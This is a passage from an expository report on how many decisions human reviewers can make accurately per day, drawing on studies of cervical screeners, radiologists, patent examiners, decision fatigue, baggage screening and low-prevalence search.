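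Three people is a very small sample. Every screener went from slow to fast, and nobody stayed at the original pace for comparison, so a change in the mix of patients between the first weeks and the last could have produced some of the effect. Eight weeks may have been too short to adapt to the faster pace. The screeners also knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful.

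A second study makes chance a less likely explanation. Elsheikh reported in a later presentation that Levi and colleagues used the same three-phase design with three other screeners and a competing system, FocalPoint, which selects ten fields instead of 22. The screeners' pace rose from 77 slides a day to 114, full manual reviews fell from 38% to 19%, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Like the first study, this one had no comparison group, but for a change in patients to explain both results, a similar change would have had to coincide with faster screening at both laboratories.

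### How 100 slides became 200

The pace in Indiana was legal. When the FDA approved the ThinPrep system in 2003, it let screeners using the system examine up to 200 slides a day, twice the manual limit. The limit for FocalPoint, set in 2008, was 170 a day.

These numbers came from the manufacturers' trials, in which few people worked a full day at the microscope. Each screener's daily rate was scaled up to eight hours from the slides they completed and the hours they worked. In the ThinPrep trial, the screener with the highest average was credited with 230 slides a day but screened for an average of only 4.2 hours a day. At the one site where screeners averaged 7.8 hours, the daily rate was 109. Nobody in the FocalPoint trial averaged more than five hours.

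Scaling up in this way assumes that people need no breaks and work as well in the eighth hour as in the fourth, and whether they do is a question in itself. The trials also left out work that screeners do in an ordinary laboratory, such as checking the patient's history and entering the result. Elsheikh estimated what this does to the time available at 200 slides a day:

- Eight hours divided by 200 is 144 seconds per slide.
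- Handling and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds, and the computer work takes 43.
- That leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each.

At 100 slides a day, the same calculation leaves 197 seconds to view each slide, or nearly 9 seconds per field. Halving the total time per slide cuts viewing time by almost three-quarters, because the fixed tasks still take the same time. The same thing will happen in any approval process where the reviewer has to open a file, log in and record a reason.

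Hologic, which makes the ThinPrep system, and the FDA did have grounds for a higher limit. The software does part of the searching, and several studies found that screeners detected more abnormalities with it than without it. But a laboratory can use that help either to screen more accurately or to screen faster. A review of published studies, summarised in Elsheikh (2015), found that the software improved the detection of high-grade lesions at between 60 and 103 slides a day, but not above 103.

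### Counting in half slides

Laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide that a screener had examined with the software and then again in full. The FDA settled this in July 2010 by counting a slide as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, one if the screener does a full manual review, and one and a half if the screener does both. The total may not exceed 100 in a working day of at least eight hours. The FDA also repeated that laboratories should never use the maximum as a target.

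If every slide starts with the selected fields, the count is:

slides counted = slides examined × (0.5 + share that get a full manual review)

A screener can therefore reach 200 slides only by never doing a full review. When 20% of slides get a full review, each slide counts as 0.7 on average and the limit is 142. By this formula, the Indiana screeners' usual pace was 66 counted slides a day and their fastest was 83. At the fastest pace they screened for 6.7 hours a day, which lowers the limit to about 84 counted slides, so even the pace they found unbearable was, on average, just within the legal limit.

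| Share that get a full review | Most slides allowed at a count of 100 | Most slides allowed at a count of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 140 |
| 3% | 188 | 132 |
| 10% | 166 | 116 |
| 20% | 142 | 100 |
| 25% | 133 | 93 |

The column for 70 reflects advice that the American Society of Cytopathology published in September 2011. Its task force, which Elsheikh chaired, recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 counted slides a day, though an individual can exceed 70. If 20% of slides get a full review, 70 counted slides equal 100 actual slides, the number above which accuracy seemed to fall. The task force also advised no more than seven hours of screening a day, and a full review for at least 15% of slides or twice the share found abnormal, whichever is greater.

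The minimum share of full reviews matters because the counting rule, though fair as a measure of time, allows the highest volume to the screeners who investigate least. A screener who sees something odd and searches the whole slide uses up three times as much of the daily allowance as one who lets it pass. An organisation that counts complex approvals more heavily than routine ones will have the same problem if its reviewers decide which approvals are complex.

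Other professional societies endorsed the recommendations, but the evidence was limited. The only two studies that had deliberately changed screeners' pace included six people in total, and the task force's chair had led one of the studies. The FDA kept its limit of 100.

Gutierrez later proposed replacing the fixed weights with personal ones. The weights would start from the median times in a federal study of 102 screeners, and the software would then time each screener and update their weights every few weeks. This would suit people who are quick and accurate, but it is as circular as a time log, because screeners could raise their own limits by rushing unless someone also measured what they missed. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a set range, which would restrict how far screeners could raise their limits this way but wouldn't prevent it.

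A better way to set the limit, which Moriarty described to Paxton, is to decide what hit rate the test needs and then find the pace at which screeners achieve it. If the goal is 95% and people reach it only at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. A limit set this way is capacity in the strict sense, but it requires measuring how accuracy changes with pace, and six screeners are too few for that.

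### The same half slide for AI

In January 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system, which replaces the microscope with a screen. An AI algorithm searches a digital image of the whole slide and shows the screener a gallery of 30 suspicious cells or clusters, with up to 30 more on request. Genius is the only device in its product class, according to a copy of an FDA listing made by the consultancy Innolitics.

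FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* still counts each case as half a slide, or as one and a half if the screener also examines the glass slide in full. Hologic's instructions for users, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), give the resulting limit as 200 cases in no less than eight hours, which again allows 144 seconds per case.

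This time Hologic recorded how long each case took. Twelve screeners at four laboratories reviewed 1,994 cases between them, with median times ranging from 46 to 148 seconds. Hologic found almost no relation between a screener's median time and the share of abnormal cases they caught. The fastest screener caught 92.3%, while one with a median of 116 seconds caught 81.3%. According to the FDA document, review time did not appear to affect performance.

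This finding is compatible with the Indiana study's because the two studies made different comparisons. Hologic compared fast screeners with slow ones, whereas Elsheikh and colleagues compared the same screeners at different speeds. A skilled screener may be quicker and more accurate than a colleague and still miss more when hurried. If skill makes people faster, a comparison between people can hide the accuracy each of them loses by rushing.

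The slowest screener in the Genius study also shows why a hit rate alone is not enough to judge accuracy. The screener caught 98.0% of the abnormal cases but wrongly flagged 27.4% of the normal ones, while the two colleagues at the same laboratory wrongly flagged 4.5% and 8.0%. The slowest screener may have spent the extra time finding real abnormalities or doubting healthy cells.

The trial also differed from ordinary work. Between 31% and 39% of its cases were abnormal, compared with about 10% in Indiana, and the screeners were not working on it full time. The trial provides some evidence that a good screener can review a case accurately in under 144 seconds, but very little evidence about whether anyone can do so 200 times in a day.

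### Radiologists

*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015) describes a similar experiment in which five radiologists reported on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed (p = .032). Four of the five did worse at the faster speed. It was a small pilot study, but it compared the same radiologists at both speeds, and doubling the speed is a much bigger change than the one in Indiana.

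The larger radiology studies are correlational. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna et al., 2018) analysed 2.9 million examinations from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Later review found 4,294 major discrepancies, about 0.15% of the total, and shifts with a major discrepancy tended to be longer and busier.

Part of that pattern would appear even if speed did no harm. A shift with more examinations has more chances to include an error:

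chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of examinations)

At a constant error rate of 0.15% per examination, the chance of at least one error is about 7% in a shift of 50 examinations and 14% in a shift of 100. Only a rise in errors per examination would show that volume made the radiologists less accurate.

Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) found that errors by brain and spine imaging specialists at one academic hospital were associated with higher shift volumes, and argued for limiting volume. Busy shifts can differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as sicker patients or more interruptions, so this study too is weaker evidence about speed than an experiment, although it comes from real work.

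### Patent examiners

All of these reviewers spend minutes on a case, while patent examiners in the United States spend about 19 hours on average, spread over two or three years. They search earlier patents and publications for anything similar to decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. An examiner must grant the patent unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse it, so a short search favours approval.

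The US patent office gives examiners less time per application with each promotion, on the theory that experience makes them faster. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through a series of promotions, each of which cut the allotted time by roughly 10% to 15%. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were below average in quality.

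The promotions were not random, so this is not a true experiment. Its advantage over the shift studies is that the time allowance drops on a particular date, while experience builds gradually. If examiners were simply getting better at recognising good applications, their grant rate should rise over the years, not jump at each promotion. Promotion can change other things at the same time, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work, but the poorer quality of the extra patents fits a shortage of time better than growing skill.

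## Whether judgement declines over a working day

The basic calculation of capacity ignores the possibility that reviewers get worse as the day goes on. If they do, the fiftieth decision will be less reliable than the fifth even when both get the same number of minutes, and true capacity will be lower than calculated.

A decline could have several causes:

- *Decision fatigue* is a drift towards the default after many choices. The default is whichever option takes the least thought, such as leaving things as they are.
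- The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in the share of rare signals that people notice when they watch for a long time.
- Ordinary tiredness and hunger depend on sleep, food and the length of the day. They would affect even a reviewer who had decided nothing since breakfast.

A cap on the number of decisions makes the most sense as a remedy for decision fatigue. Breaks are the obvious remedy for the vigilance decrement, and shorter shifts for tiredness.

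### The Israeli parole rulings

The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) recorded when judges took their two daily food breaks, which split the day into three sessions. Judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session. That share fell gradually to nearly zero by the end of the session and jumped back to about 65% after the break. The study covered more than 1,000 rulings by eight experienced judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*.

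Refusing parole keeps the prisoner in prison, so it is plausibly the default for a tired judge. But a judge who has just had lunch has both rested and eaten, so a rise in approvals after lunch is not enough to distinguish decision fatigue from hunger.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of the cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they took legal representation into account.

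Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that judges managing their time sensibly could produce much of the decline. Suppose a ruling in the prisoner's favour takes seven minutes and a refusal takes five, and the judge can guess from the thickness of the file how long a case will take. With six minutes left before lunch, a judge who wants to finish on time will start a likely refusal but not a likely release. The last cases before each break will then be mostly refusals, even if the judge isn't tired.

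The judges may still have grown tired, but the fall from 65% to nearly zero does not show how much, so it is not a sound basis for setting a daily limit on decisions.

### Loan officers, analysts and inspectors

Nobody can check whether a refusal of parole was correct, but loan decisions are easier to judge because the bank later finds out who paid. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed 26,501 requests to change the terms of a loan, which 30 credit officers at one bank decided in March 2016. Officers averaged 46 requests a day, and the highest daily total was 134. They approved 40%, so Baer and Schnall treat refusal as the default.

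A typical request had an estimated 36% chance of approval before 11 am, after allowing for the officer, the size of the loan, the credit rating and other recorded facts. The chance was about 4 percentage points lower between noon and 2 pm, roughly back to the morning level between 3 and 5 pm, and nearly 4 points lower again after 5 pm. Officers usually had lunch between 1 and 3 pm, which fits the idea that a break helps, though the bank did not record when they took breaks.

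This effect is far smaller than the one in the parole study, and small compared with the differences between officers. In the statistical model, the largest coefficient for an individual officer was 12 times the largest for a time of day.

Baer and Schnall estimated that if officers had kept to their early-morning approval rate, they would have approved 569 more requests, and 32 more customers would have repaid as a result. They put the cost of the lost approvals at $509,023 for the month. The estimate assumes that approval itself makes customers more likely to repay. If officers were approving customers they had good reason to trust, based on information missing from the bank's data, the bank would have recovered less from the extra approvals.

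The loan officers drifted towards refusal, which is at least cautious. Where reviewers approve nearly everything, approval is the easy option, and drifting towards it would let more bad decisions through.

Financial analysts' judgement may also decline over a day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026), which covers 23 articles, includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts. Analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. But if analysts choose the order of their work, they may leave the companies they know least until last, which could also explain the drop in accuracy.

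Ibanez and Toffel (2020) found that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had been inspecting that day, and also when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. A reviewer who wants to go home could approve the last decisions of the day as hastily as one who is tired.

The medical evidence is mixed. According to The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?*, a 2025 review by Maier and colleagues covered 82 studies, and 45% of the tests in them showed significant decision fatigue. Chance alone would produce about 5%. But studies in this field have often used the time of day as a stand-in for fatigue, and patients who come late may differ from those who come early.

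### Nurses at the end and start of a shift

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) compares tired and fresh nurses working at the same hour on Sweden's medical advice line. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-point scale. Calls reach the available nurses in an essentially random order. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift work alongside colleagues who have just arrived.

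The morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been there for 36 minutes and had handled about four. Comparing them is close to an ideal test of whether decisions get worse later in a shift.

Andersson and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data. They expected tired nurses to give their usual rating for that type of call more often, and to rate more calls as urgent because that is the safe choice. The odds of a nurse giving the usual rating were 1.07 times as high on the morning shift (95% interval 0.94 to 1.20), and urgency ratings differed by 0.05 standard deviations. Ratings before and after breaks differed slightly, in the opposite direction from the one they expected. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had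 the predicted effect.

Time of day can be a misleading guide to fatigue because the cases may change too. In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 am and 19.3% at around 6 pm. Andersson and colleagues think the callers probably differed, partly because ordinary clinics close in the evening.

The Swedish result conflicts with the bank's less than it appears to. If nurses normally give their usual rating half the time, multiplying the odds by 1.2 would raise that to 54.5%. The data make a collapse like the one in the parole study very unlikely for these nurses, but don't rule out a shift of 4 percentage points.

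The results also describe how the nurses tended to rate, not how accurately they rated, since nobody checked which ratings were right. The nurses worked ordinary shifts, mostly of six to eight hours, with a lunch break and one or two shorter breaks, so the study doesn't show how people decide after twelve hours of work or a night without sleep.

### Where the 20-minute rule came from

Research on vigilance began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such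 work to 30 minutes at a time. In later research, performance typically declined within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray at European airports should not normally review images for more than 20 minutes continuously. They must then stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes, though they can do other work. The rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

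The 20-minute figure did not come from research on X-ray images. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport security expert who said it was probably based on vigilance research. Looking for a knife in a suitcase differs from watching a clock hand or a radar screen, because the X-ray image stays on the screen while the screener searches it. A radar operator who looks away for a moment may miss the signal for good.

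### Trials of longer sessions

Buser and colleagues tested longer screening sessions at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to work either the usual sessions of about 20 minutes or sessions of up to 60 minutes, which they could end early if they felt tired. The analysis covered 22 screeners with the longer limit and 19 with the usual one. Real bags almost never contain weapons or other threats, so the airport measured hit rates with seeded cases, in which software added pictures of threats to the X-rays of real bags.

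The two groups had nearly identical hit rates, 85.5% with the longer limit and 85.7% with the usual one. But sessions under the longer limit averaged only 35 minutes, so the trial provides less evidence about a full hour than its design suggests. Hit rates fell during a session only when images came quickly. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier airport study with the same pattern, in which screeners who analysed more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of the threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

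On average, screeners in the trial said that the work became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could allow 30 or 40 minutes if other trials confirm their results. Their trial took place in a quiet room away from the passengers, and screeners who must stay for a fixed time may do worse than those who can leave before it ends.

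A much larger set of records shows a slight decline even within the existing limit. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 seeded images seen by 1,482 screeners in sessions of up to 25 minutes. An increase of one standard deviation in time on task lowered the odds of a hit by 2.6%, or about 0.3 percentage points at a hit rate of 87%. Working in a quiet room instead of at the checkpoint raised the hit rate by 1.1 points. Both effects were small compared with the differences between screeners.

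Buser and colleagues also found that screeners made faster decisions and sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on. *Time on task effects during interactive visual search* (2024) reports that people in simulated baggage searches also sped up and became more likely to answer that nothing was there. One explanation is that people save effort by searching less. If so, part of the apparent decline in judgement comes from reviewers spending less time on later decisions.

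### Two hundred mammograms in a row

Breast screening is closer to expert approval than baggage screening is, because specialists examine each case at their own pace and choose when to rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from more than a million women, read by 360 experts in England. Between the first case of a session and the 200th read without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts' average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%.

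In half of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases doesn't explain the decline in recalls.

Most of the avoided recalls were false alarms, and the share of cancers that experts detected did not change significantly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves the longer experts spend on the task, and that experts should be free to read mammograms for several sessions without interruption.

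The evidence on missed cancers is less reassuring than that conclusion. Their best estimate is that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five further cases. Over 100 further cases, this compounds:

0.998^20 ≈ 0.96

That is a fall of about 4%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 11% to a rise of 2%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast this with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which found that detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%. Detection may well decline by the same small amount in both countries.

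Both sets of results fit the idea that experts need stronger signs before they recall someone as a session goes on. This prevents many false alarms but may miss a few cancers. English experts recalled women most often at the start of the working day, and a shorter break only partly restored that higher rate. An organisation that worries more about bad approvals than about delays may therefore value breaks, even if they lead reviewers to stop more good decisions.

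### From fatigue to a daily number

Suppose an approver's hit rate starts at 80% and, as in Norway, falls by 5% of its value over every 100 decisions. The rate would reach a floor of 75% after about 125 decisions without a break. At 3 minutes each, that is more than six hours of review, so someone with five usable hours would run out of time first.

But the decline might depend on time spent reviewing rather than the number of decisions. English experts averaged 69 seconds per case, so 100 cases took them nearly two hours. If the hit rate falls by 5% of its value roughly every two hours, five unbroken hours would lower it from 80% to about 70%, well below the floor. The same evidence would then justify a limit on continuous review time, regardless of the number of decisions.

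Nobody has measured which of these is right for approvals that take several minutes each, so we can't set a daily limit from fatigue alone. The time each decision takes will usually keep the total lower anyway. A reviewer who spends 25 minutes on each case can finish only 12 in five hours, far fewer than the counts at which these studies found any decline.

Session limits don't supply a daily number either. A screener who alternated 20 minutes of images with 10 minutes of other work for eight hours could review images for 320 minutes without breaking the European rule. At 5.4 images a minute, that is more than 1,700 bags.

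Limiting the length of sessions makes the reviewing take longer overall. Fitting 300 minutes of review into 20-minute sessions with 10-minute gaps takes about seven and a half hours, compared with about six and a quarter for 40-minute sessions. If the reviewer can do other useful work in the gaps, the organisation loses little.

Short sessions suit a steady stream of quick, similar approvals. If a contract takes 45 minutes to read, a compulsory stop after 20 minutes might force the reviewer to reread part of it. It would be more sensible to let reviewers choose when to take a break between contracts, as long as the next one can wait.

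## How the share of bad cases changes what a reviewer catches

About a third of the slides that screeners reviewed when testing Hologic's Genius system were abnormal, while baggage screeners almost never see a real weapon. The share of bad cases affects the hit rate as much as time and tiredness do, because people who rarely see a bad case want more evidence before they call anything bad. An approver who catches 80% of bad decisions in a test full of them may catch a much smaller share at work, where they are rarer.

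### Sensitivity and the threshold for refusing

Signal detection theory explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose a reviewer's impression of how suspicious each decision looks can be placed on a numerical scale. Bad decisions look more suspicious on average, but some good decisions look more suspicious than some bad ones.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The *threshold*, which psychologists usually call the criterion, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer refuses. More time or better information can raise sensitivity. Lowering the threshold also catches more bad decisions, but it stops more good ones.

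If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, sensitivity follows from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 70% of bad decisions and wrongly stops 5% of good ones has a d′ of 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. A colleague who catches 90% and wrongly stops 19% has almost the same d′, which means the colleague is no better at telling good decisions from bad but stops decisions more readily.

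The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what each kind of error costs. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a reviewer should refuse when

(probability of this evidence if the decision is bad ÷ probability if it is good) > (good decisions per bad decision) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

When 1% of decisions are bad, there are 99 good ones for every bad one, and when 0.1% are bad, there are 999. So if bad decisions become a tenth as common, a reviewer needs evidence about ten times as strong to justify refusing.

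Suppose a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% are the best trade-off when 1% of decisions are bad. The formula then implies that a miss is about 29 times as bad as a false alarm. If the share of bad decisions falls to 0.1% and nothing else changes, the best threshold gives a hit rate of only 29% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The reviewer is still just as able to tell good decisions from bad ones, but approves most of the bad ones.

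That is sensible if the formula gives misses and false alarms the right weights. But the reviewer mostly feels the effects of a false alarm, such as a delayed project or an annoyed colleague, while the harm from a miss usually falls on someone else, often months later. A reviewer who weighs only the effects they feel will refuse too rarely. Keeping the original threshold at a base rate of 0.1% makes sense if a miss is about 300 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for the most serious reserved approvals.

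### A hundred approvals a day

The table shows what happens if a reviewer with 100 approvals a day keeps the threshold fixed, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | 1% bad | 0.1% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions submitted per day | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bad decisions caught per day | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Good decisions wrongly stopped per day | 4.95 | 5.0 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 12% | 1.4% |
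| Average time between catches | 1.4 days | 14 days |

At the lower base rate, this reviewer wrongly stops about 70 good decisions for every bad one caught. The reviewer learns from these refusals only if colleagues report back, and then learns that the suspicions were nearly always mistaken. The reviewer misses a bad decision about once in 33 working days, and people may never connect the eventual damage with the approval.

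If one case in 1,000 is bad, someone who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time and will score higher than a reviewer who judges 95% of cases correctly. An employer who rewards overall accuracy, or who tracks complaints about wrongful refusals, therefore encourages reviewers to approve cases without reading them.

### Experiments with rare targets

Psychologists call the base rate *prevalence*, and they call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with a search task somewhat like baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, but 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials.

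Wolfe and Van Wert later varied the prevalence of targets in a wave over 1,000 trials. According to their abstract, which Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, people's thresholds changed with the prevalence, but their sensitivity stayed the same. When 98% of the simulated bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms and took much longer to decide that a bag was clear.

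The largest synthesis of such experiments, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), supports this account. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

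Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, for how long someone searches before giving up. People who expect to find nothing stop sooner. A low share of bad cases could therefore shorten review times, and in a time log it would look as if each decision needed less time.

Training offers limited protection. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found the same effect in newly trained airport security officers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that after a burst of bags that often contained threats, the officers were more willing to report a threat in the ordinary bags that followed. Their sensitivity also rose, so a lower threshold for reporting threats may not fully explain the change.

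In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe report that experts reading mammograms missed 30% of cancers during clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The two settings may have differed in other ways, since people can be more careful when they know they are being tested.

An overall base rate can also hide how rare each kind of fault is. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 banned items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

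Players also had little practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not be the only cause of the misses. Either way, an approver who reliably catches duplicate invoices could still miss the one contract a year that signs away a patent.

Wandering attention probably contributes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Incentives may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but that prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

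### When people start to see problems everywhere

Nearly all of this evidence concerns visual search, in which the target is either there or not. Many approvals require the reviewer to judge where a category ends, such as whether a contract's terms count as unfair, and in those cases the drift can be in the opposite direction.

*When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. An approver who rarely sees an unfair contract might similarly begin to object to harmless ones.

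When targets are rare, feedback seems to determine whether people become more or less willing to report one. People who are told after each answer whether they were right learn that targets are rare and become more reluctant to report them. Without feedback, people may suspect they are overlooking something and report more. Even in visual search, Caruso and colleagues found a significantly larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in experiments with feedback on every trial.

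When bad cases are rare, an organisation that tells approvers the outcome of every decision will mostly tell them that their approvals were fine. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for rare fake IDs, advises against using such feedback to reduce misses.

### Inserting false threats

Many airports try to counter the effect by making threats seem more common. Software adds pictures of threats, called seeded cases, to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once if they have spotted one. Regulations in many countries require this practice, known as threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

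The US government also uses these images to assess its screeners, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take remedial training.

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that worked was bursts of trials with many targets and with feedback. The experimenters inserted ten blocks of 40 bags, with targets in half the bags, into a series of 1,000 simulated bags with targets in 2%.

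According to Chen and Howe, people then missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but they made more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials, so the bursts have to be repeated. In this experiment they made up 400 of the 1,400 bags.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the seeded cases instead of grouping them. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that contained a T and were followed by immediate feedback raised the hit rate on the real displays without significantly increasing false alarms.

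The benefit depended on what the seeded cases contained. When students had to look for either a T or an O and every seeded display contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, 80% of the seeded displays contained one letter and 20% the other. The hit rate for the common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The hit rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance.

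Eye tracking showed that the students looked at about as many items as before, but looked first at those that resembled the letter they had encountered most often, which may explain the result. By analogy, an approver who often sees seeded invoices with wrong bank details would get better at checking bank details but might still overlook a conflict of interest.

Chen and Howe had a less encouraging result with simulated mammograms. For the same total effort, they compared having two people read every image with having one person read them all, along with many extra images that each contained a target. The extra images raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, hits and false alarms both rose, so they did not recommend a clinical trial. With only 14 first readers, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

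In their other experiment, which used letters, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there when targets seemed common, and 13.5 seconds when targets seemed rare. If approvers respond the same way, seeding enough cases to keep them alert will also slow each real approval, and a daily limit has to allow for both the seeded cases and the slower approvals.

There is less evidence from actual airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the inserted images, compared with airports that hadn't. But US performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how much the system helps or which settings work best. Some inserted images also look unrealistic, and screeners may learn to recognise the fakes instead of real threats.

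A few seeded cases are enough to measure a reviewer's hit rate but probably won't improve it much. Becker and colleagues seeded between one in six and one in four of the cases in their experiments. At that rate, someone with 100 approvals a day would get 17 to 25 that aren't real decisions.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks run software that flags unusual transactions, and staff review the alerts to decide which to investigate. If a transaction still looks suspicious after the investigation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government. In a GAO example summarised by the software company Napier AI, a large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Staff investigated 60 of them and filed nine reports, about one for every 780 alerts.

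The example comes from one bank, and the yield of 0.1% is not the base rate of money laundering. Nobody checked whether the other 6,991 alerts were all harmless, and a report records only a suspicion of crime.

The figures give some indication of the first reviewers' threshold for sending a transaction to investigation. Even if all 60 investigations began with harmless transactions, the reviewers' false-alarm rate was below 1%. At the 5% rate in the earlier example, they would have sent about 350 harmless transactions for investigation. But a low false-alarm rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't show how carefully they looked.

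Banks also learn little from the reports they file. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the US Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured how useful the reports were, for example by counting those that led to investigations, but did not consistently share the results with banks. Industry representatives wanted more feedback. Reviewers could use it to learn which suspicions were worth reporting, though not what they had missed.

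### Repeated alerts in clinics

Doctors get a similar stream of alerts from electronic health records, for example when a new prescription interacts with another drug or a patient is due for a vaccine. Overriding a drug alert resembles approving a decision, since the prescription goes ahead.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York City received over three and a half years. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

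Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, so a clinician who received two more per visit than a colleague would accept reminders about half as often. The rate was a further 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

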